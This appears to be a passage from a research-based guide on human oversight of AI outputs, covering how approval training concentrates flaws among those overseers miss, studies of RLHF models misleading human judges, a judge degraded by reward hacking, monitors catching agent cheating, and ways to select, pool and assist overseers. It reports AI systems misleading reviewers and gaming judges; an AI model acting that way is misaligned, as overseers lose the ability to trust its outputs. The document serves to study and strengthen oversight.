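The last two rows show that harm can fall even when the catch rate falls. If the AI learns to replace the rejected outputs with sound ones, fewer flaws get through, although the overseer catches a smaller share of them. If it instead replaces every rejected flaw with the kind the overseer missed, many more get through. For the overseer who did not take the course, the new batch is safer than the first only if it contains fewer than about 71 flaws.

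The size of the drop depends on how much flaws differ in visibility. If *m* is the average catch rate and *s*² is the variance in catch rates between flaws, the catch rate on the new mix is

*m* − *s*² / (1 − *m*)

In the example, *m* is 0.45 and *s*² is 0.1225, which gives 0.23. The drop can be much smaller. In the AI-scored teaching videos, larger planted errors were easier to catch. Dong and colleagues' figures imply that one round of selection would lower the catch rate for these errors only from 42% to 40%, assuming equal numbers of each size. The real drop would probably be larger, because errors of the same size also differ in how easy they are to see.

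### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model applies only if the overseer's verdicts reach the AI. A hospital that buys a fixed system and never sends its doctors' corrections to the supplier won't cause this shift, though the supplier's next version may reflect other customers' approval.

It also assumes that one round of training completes the shift. Real training changes the mix gradually. It may stop early, or it may continue until nearly all the remaining flaws are hidden and the catch rate approaches 10%.

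The two kinds of flaw must also have separate causes. If an AI makes both visible and hidden errors because it does not know how two drugs interact, correcting the visible errors may teach it enough to avoid the hidden ones. Finally, the model leaves out the possibility that someone else discovers a hidden flaw later or that the overseer learns to recognise it.

### People's error rates before and after training

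*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after it was trained for approval. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

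| Task and source of the approval signal | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, people's judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59% → 35% |
| Stories, chatbot users' general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests in place of a person | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70% → 52% |

After the model was trained on human approval, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The right-hand column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the fall. Less effort can't explain it either, because people used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after the model's training. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the outputs were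 correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

The study became a standard example of training that teaches a model to mislead people, but later work found serious problems with it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the study's code had cut the stories very short. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The model that predicted approval was not given the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check the answer. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut off.

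Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as predicted approval rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn correct answers, but not all of the original result.

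Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. The 2024 error rates are still valid measurements of how people judged those models, which were small and are now old. But they are poor evidence of how much ordinary training on approval raises error rates. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real.

Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because human raters often can't check everything either. An overseer who approves reports without opening the sources is in that position. On this reading, the two sets of results are consistent. Training on approval improved accuracy when the judge had the evidence, but not when the judge saw only the argument.

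### An AI judge that gets worse during training

More recently, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person. The judge stayed the same throughout training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

As training went on, the judge approved more solutions but became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy rose and then fell. When the researchers weakened the judge further, its performance fell faster. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising approval and could not have known when to stop training.

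This is the clearest demonstration that a judge's error rate can become outdated even if the judge does not change. It does not show how quickly this would happen with people, who can learn during the process, or with judges of work that has no single correct answer.

### Errors in AI-written research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument about approval to AI systems that do alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps assess whether the next is safe. They argue that the assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it.

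The argument depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that humans misjudge in systematic ways, such as deciding how much an honesty test on one model reveals about a more capable one. If developers use human approval to train AI systems to do such research, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers tend to miss.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect problems. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. The systems may produce more research than people can review carefully, or rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Copies of the same model may share errors, so ten papers that each suggest a system is safe provide much less than ten papers' worth of evidence if they all rest on one mistaken assumption.

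In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists commonly believed light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and then Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on this, because the first sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous system.

The paper presents an argument without measurements, and it does not test how well reviewers catch errors in AI-written research. It also states that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. The argument is strongest for broad judgments about safety and weaker for research whose results people can check directly.

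Carlsmith (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, arguing that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of evaluating. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, adds that people can still read and understand what current models produce, and could have AI systems replicate important results many times. But replication by copies of one model would not expose an error they all share, and Leike concedes that his team has made little progress on hard tasks that lack clear standards.

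### Better feedback and other checks

Training on feedback removes whatever the feedback can detect, so better feedback can remove flaws that were previously hidden. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advised people on what to buy. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the buyer had seen how the purchase turned out. An AI simulated the buyers, the outcomes and the ratings used in training. Two hundred real people then tried the chatbots in a simulated shop:

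| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product met their needs | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart by the end of the conversation. They could see the difference once they knew the outcome, and the chatbot trained on outcomes had fewer flaws. Relying on outcomes works when they arrive soon and do little damage, as with a television the buyer can return, but a hospital can't wait to see which treatment plans harm patients.

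In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic, a copy of the model that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge's performance then held up for much longer, and the trained model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The researchers had to restrict the critic because it otherwise won almost every exchange. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, by contrast, made the problem worse.

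Direct measurement can replace approval for some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery, and used benchmarks chosen in advance to judge which methods worked. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported method. However, the approach needs a benchmark, so it can't address faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

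An extra check helps only if it catches flaws that the overseer misses, which can be difficult for AI judges. In the 2026 study *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, AI judges compared pairs of answers in which the one written with the help of user feedback should have won. When a small model had written the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 68% for the small model itself. When the answers came from a larger model nearly as capable as Gemini, both Gemini and the larger model were right only about 54% of the time, so using a different judge was no better than self-assessment.

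### When to measure again, and on which outputs

An employer should measure overseers' error rates again whenever the AI changes, just as courses on AI-generated images need retesting with each new generator. Such changes include a new version, new instructions and any training that used the overseers' verdicts. If the developer updates the system continually, the employer should also retest on a regular schedule. No experiment has established how long a human error rate stays valid, and Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on the judge and the amount of training.

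The test should use fresh outputs from the current system. In the two-kinds model, an overseer retested on the original 100 flaws would again catch 45%, but would catch only 23% at work. The old test is still useful for comparison. If the overseer's score falls on new flaws but holds steady on old ones, the outputs have changed rather than the overseer.

To find the new flaws, the employer has to check a random sample of approved outputs more thoroughly than the overseers did. This is slow when flaws are rare. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are flawed, and the overseer catches 45% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound outputs, about 55 flaws will remain among nearly 9,000 approved outputs. A check of 300 approved outputs would find about two. That is too few to estimate a catch rate, but each one shows what sort of flaw to plant in the next test. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from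 45% to 23% with reasonable reliability takes about 70 flaws in each test, or more if some flaws fool nearly everyone.

The results should give a separate rate for each kind of flaw. In the model, the rates of 80% and 10% remain correct after the mix of flaws changes, but the average of 45% does not. The employer should also keep the test items and the overseers' verdicts on them out of the AI's training. Otherwise the AI may improve on those items without improving elsewhere, and the test will no longer represent its ordinary work.

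## Selecting, combining and assisting overseers

Besides training overseers, an employer can catch more flaws by choosing people who are already good at the task, having several people judge each output, or giving overseers an AI assistant. Much of the evidence on selecting people and pooling their judgments comes from face comparison, where ability varies widely and researchers know the right answers.

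### Choosing people with exceptional ability

Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, usually without any training. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for them in an Australian police force, where 1,600 employees took three online tests of remembering new faces and matching photographs. Only 15 people scored at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm on every test. Another 39 reached that level on average across the three.

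The researchers retested 38 of these 54 people weeks later on ten new tests, which guards against choosing people who were just lucky the first time. As a group, they were 20% better than students. In one test, they had to decide whether a person appeared in a line-up of similar faces that software had picked. Those who met the strict criterion were right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for the whole group. Neither figure differed significantly from that of forensic facial examiners, who are specialists with years of training.

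In *Solving the Border Control Problem* (Bobak, Dowsett and Bate, 2016), seven super-recognisers were better than ordinary participants at telling matching faces from non-matching ones, with a d′ of 4.23 compared with 2.82 on a standard test. A third group, who could earn extra money for accuracy, had a d′ of 3.08. This was not significantly higher than that of the ordinary participants, but the third group was more willing to say that two photographs showed the same person. Paying for accuracy therefore seems to have changed people's threshold for declaring a match more than their skill, though with 20 people in each of these two groups, the study could have missed a small gain.

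An overseer can be good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones (high d′) and still set a poor cut-off for passing them. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave 37 super-recognisers and 16 forensic examiners a professional test of 20 difficult face pairs. The two groups were about equally accurate, but super-recognisers strongly favoured "same person", and almost a third of their errors were highly confident false matches. Examiners made no errors of that kind and answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time, which super-recognisers almost never did. An employer who selects overseers on d′ alone could similarly end up with people who confidently pass flawed outputs.

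Exceptional ability can also be narrow. The Australian super-recognisers had a smaller advantage when they compared bodies without seeing the faces, and none when they had to remember where they had seen a face. Nobody in these studies reviewed AI-written reports or code, so an employer can't assume that a general talent for catching flaws exists. The safest way to select overseers is to test them on a sample of the work they would do.

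### From a selection test to the job

A selection test is useful only to the extent that it predicts performance at work. In *Super-recognizers* (Ramon, Bobak and White, 2019), the researchers simulated the recruitment of face specialists under ideal conditions. Their results follow roughly from a simple formula:

gain in accuracy at work = r × z × SD

Here r is the correlation between test scores and accuracy at work, z is how many standard deviations the selected people's average test score lies above the mean, and SD is the standard deviation of accuracy at work. In the simulation, SD was about 10 percentage points. If the employer takes only people who score more than two standard deviations above the mean, z is about 2.4, and a correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of about 12 points. With a threshold of one standard deviation, the gain is about 8 points.

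Ramon and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.5 as the best case. Two standard tests had correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 with a task like that of passport officers, but the correlation with finding a person in a crowd was only 0.18. At 0.18, even the stricter threshold gains only about 4 points, and it would leave an employer only two or three people to hire from 100 applicants.

Laboratory advantages may shrink on the job for other reasons too. Test photographs usually have better lighting and less variation than real ones, and a test of a few minutes does not show how someone performs at the end of a shift. Although the tasks on which the police super-recognisers did well were realistic, researchers set them, and nobody measured the super-recognisers' errors on duty.

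### Two overseers who miss the same flaws

Suppose two overseers each miss 40% of flaws and wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs, and the employer rejects any output that either of them flags. If their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of flaws (0.4 × 0.4). But if they mostly miss the same hard flaws, the figure might be 30%. Out of 100 flaws, both would then miss the same 30, and each would miss another 10 that the other catches.

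With 100 flawed outputs among 10,000, and false alarms that are independent, the results are:

| | Flaws missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 40 | 990 |
| Two overseers, independent misses | 16 | 1,881 |
| Two overseers, mostly shared misses | 30 | 1,881 |
| One overseer with a lower cut-off | 26 | 1,881 |

The last row shows what the first overseer could achieve alone by flagging more readily. If the two overseers mostly miss the same flaws, hiring the second is worse than asking the first to flag more readily. The comparison is closer if their false alarms overlap as much as their misses do. The pair would then raise about 1,360 false alarms and miss 30 flaws, while one overseer with that many false alarms would miss about 33.

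The overlap can be expressed as a correlation, φ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If each overseer misses a share m of flaws, both miss

m² + φm(1 − m)

The 30% in the example corresponds to a φ of about 0.58. For wrong exclusions by two fingerprint examiners, φ was only about 0.1. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured φ on the held-out part of a set of 3,957 questions, many of them about deception, bias or unsafe actions by AI agents. φ was 0.60 between two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model. With these correlations, if each overseer missed 40% of flaws, two models would both miss about 30%, and a person and a model would both miss about 26%. The paper's correlations cover every kind of wrong answer, so they are only a rough guide to shared misses.

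### Averaging examiners and algorithms

Instead of letting either overseer reject an output, an employer can average their ratings. Averaging cancels some of the noise in each person's impression. For n overseers with equal d′ and a correlation of ρ between their noise, the pooled value is

pooled d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Two independent overseers, each with a d′ of 1.5, have a combined d′ of 2.12. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the combined d′ is only 1.73, and adding more overseers with the same correlation can't raise it above 2.12. Adding a different kind of overseer can therefore help more than adding several similar ones.

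Phillips and colleagues (2018) report results from a difficult face-matching test in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. Averaging the ratings of several forensic facial examiners improved accuracy, and combining one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners. The test had 184 participants, including 57 forensic facial examiners, according to UMD Right Now, the University of Maryland's news site.

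The quality of the algorithm mattered. Forensic Magazine's *Who is Better at Face Recognition* (2018) reports that a 2015 algorithm did about as well as the average student, while a 2016 algorithm did as well as fingerprint examiners.

The 20-pair professional test helps explain why people and algorithms combine well. When two photographs showed different people, pairs that looked more alike to humans tended to get lower similarity scores from the algorithms, so humans and algorithms were less likely to be wrong about the same pairs. Combinations of human experts and algorithms achieved AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99.

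Nineteen forensic laboratories also took that test, each submitting one answer from a team of two to seven people. Their results allow a rough comparison of pooling with selection and training:

| Method | Comparison | AUC | Approximate difference in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-minute lesson on ears and facial marks | Students before and after | 0.83 → 0.88 | 0.3 |
| Selection | Novices and super-recognisers | 0.76 and 0.88 | 0.65 |
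| Group decisions | Single examiners and laboratories | 0.91 and 0.97 | 0.85 |

The lesson used different photographs from the other two comparisons, and the laboratories may have had better tools as well as more people. Even so, selection and pooling seem to offer more than training, and the half-day course achieved nothing. Selection and pooling also take more work. The police force had to screen about 100 people for each one who met the strict criterion, and a team of three takes at least three times the labour of one person. A short lesson that works is worth giving to everyone, whatever else the employer does. It may also add to the benefit of selection, since people with exceptional face recognition also did better with training on AI-generated faces.

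If a second person is too expensive, one overseer can judge the same item more than once. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that combining repeated decisions by one person improved face matching. Combining decisions this way can correct lapses, but it can't catch a flaw that the person misses every time.

### CriticGPT and invented problems

An AI assistant can do part of the overseer's search for flaws. An early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide bugs in AI-written answers and describe each one. The same programmers then rated competing reviews of the altered answers, and the researchers used these ratings to train the model to write better reviews.

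CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than the programmers OpenAI normally hired. Those programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But it reported nonexistent bugs and trivial faults more often than people did. Longer reviews caught more bugs and contained more false claims, much as a lower cut-off for flagging flaws produces more hits and more false alarms.

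Programmers who edited CriticGPT's reviews were more thorough than programmers working alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself, and contributed mainly by removing invented or trivial problems from its reviews.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who saw its review agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. Without a review, second raters found a substantial problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison doesn't show how much the critic improved people's judgment, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have accepted problems that weren't real.

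CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest because it used an old model on short pieces of code. But overseers still face the problem it exposed, which is working out which of the flaws an assistant reports are real.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A person and an AI are complementary if they are more accurate together than either is alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, some of them false. An AI checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote.

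But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on these uncertain cases. Showing people the checker's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better. Individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people had this evidence, but in a later round that earlier participants could join, so practice may explain part of the gain over 89.3%.

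In a final round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them verdicts with reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. With practice, they apparently no longer needed the assistant's help, although weaker raters may also have dropped out.

Newer work has had less success. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from science to deception. Sending uncertain questions to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, so the researchers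 could not use it to choose which cases to send to people.

Xu and colleagues also tried breaking questions into smaller tasks and giving people the uncertain ones. This did not help with deception. When the conversation was about gardening, for example, the model produced tasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement. The majority answer of three people was correct 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet's 65.3%, but they were often right on different questions:

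| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would give 78% accuracy. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which AI models do badly, so the room for improvement may be smaller in ordinary work.

People were less useful as a check on AI when they had AI help. When they saw up to three candidate answers with short reasons, their accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. It rose by 7.3 points on questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. They also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans by AI agents (81.2% instead of 89.7%) and accepted more of the safe ones. The study did not randomly assign people to the conditions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

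### Good advice that people overruled

People can also give an AI too little weight. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each judged ten statements, half of them lies, about events such as a car accident or a stay in hospital. Beside each statement, participants saw a verdict and a confidence level from a supposed AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that either 89% or 54% of them were right.

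| | Accurate detector | Weak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone (AUC) | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| People who saw its verdicts (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.57 |

People given the accurate detector would have been much more accurate if they had copied its verdicts. Those given the weak detector were not significantly more accurate than the detector alone. The study had no group without advice, but people in other studies could barely tell lies from truths, so the accurate detector probably still helped the people who used it.

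The formula for weighting features suggests that people gave the accurate detector too little weight. Suppose their own impressions had a d′ of 0.20, the average in earlier research, and were independent of the detector's verdicts. The detector's AUC corresponds to a d′ of about 1.81, so the best weighting would give it nine times the weight of a person's own impression. Someone who gave their own impression twice the detector's weight would get an AUC of 0.76, the same as in the experiment.

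Participants' judgments differed most from the detector's when it classified a statement as a lie with high confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest this is because people are reluctant to accuse others and overestimate their own ability to spot lies. An extreme rating also leaves more room for disagreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap did not grow in the same way when the detector classified a statement as true with high confidence.

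### When a person adds to an AI checker

Suppose an AI checker labels each output flawed or sound, and a person can reverse its verdict. The person improves accuracy if they correct more wrong verdicts than they spoil right ones:

(1 − a) × h > a × f

Here a is the checker's accuracy, h is the share of its wrong verdicts that the person reverses, and f is the share of its right verdicts that the person reverses. For these reversals to raise accuracy, h has to be more than nine times f if the checker is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times f if it is right 99% of the time. For the doctor who overruled the imaginary DocBot, h was only four times f, so accuracy fell.

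If a missed flaw does much more harm than a false alarm, the employer should apply the rule separately to outputs the checker passes and outputs it flags. Letting a person reverse passes may be worthwhile even if most of the person's reversals are mistaken, while reversing a flag needs stronger evidence.

A person can add more if they see only the cases where the checker is likely to be wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyses how strongly the errors of the person and the AI are correlated, and how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Google DeepMind experiment worked because the checker's confidence identified cases where people were better. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than when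 the better of the two worked alone.

To find out whether overseers help, an employer needs outputs with known answers and three verdicts on each: the AI's, an overseer's after seeing the AI's advice, and an overseer's without it. Different overseers should give the last two, so that nobody judges the same output twice. The employer should compare the results separately for outputs the AI got right and outputs it got wrong, because an overall average can hide a drop in useful corrections.

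A checker that is right 90% of the time makes about 100 errors on 1,000 outputs, which is enough to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share of its errors that overseers correct. With a checker that is right 99% of the time, it would take 10,000 outputs to produce as many errors, unless the employer deliberately adds cases the checker gets wrong.
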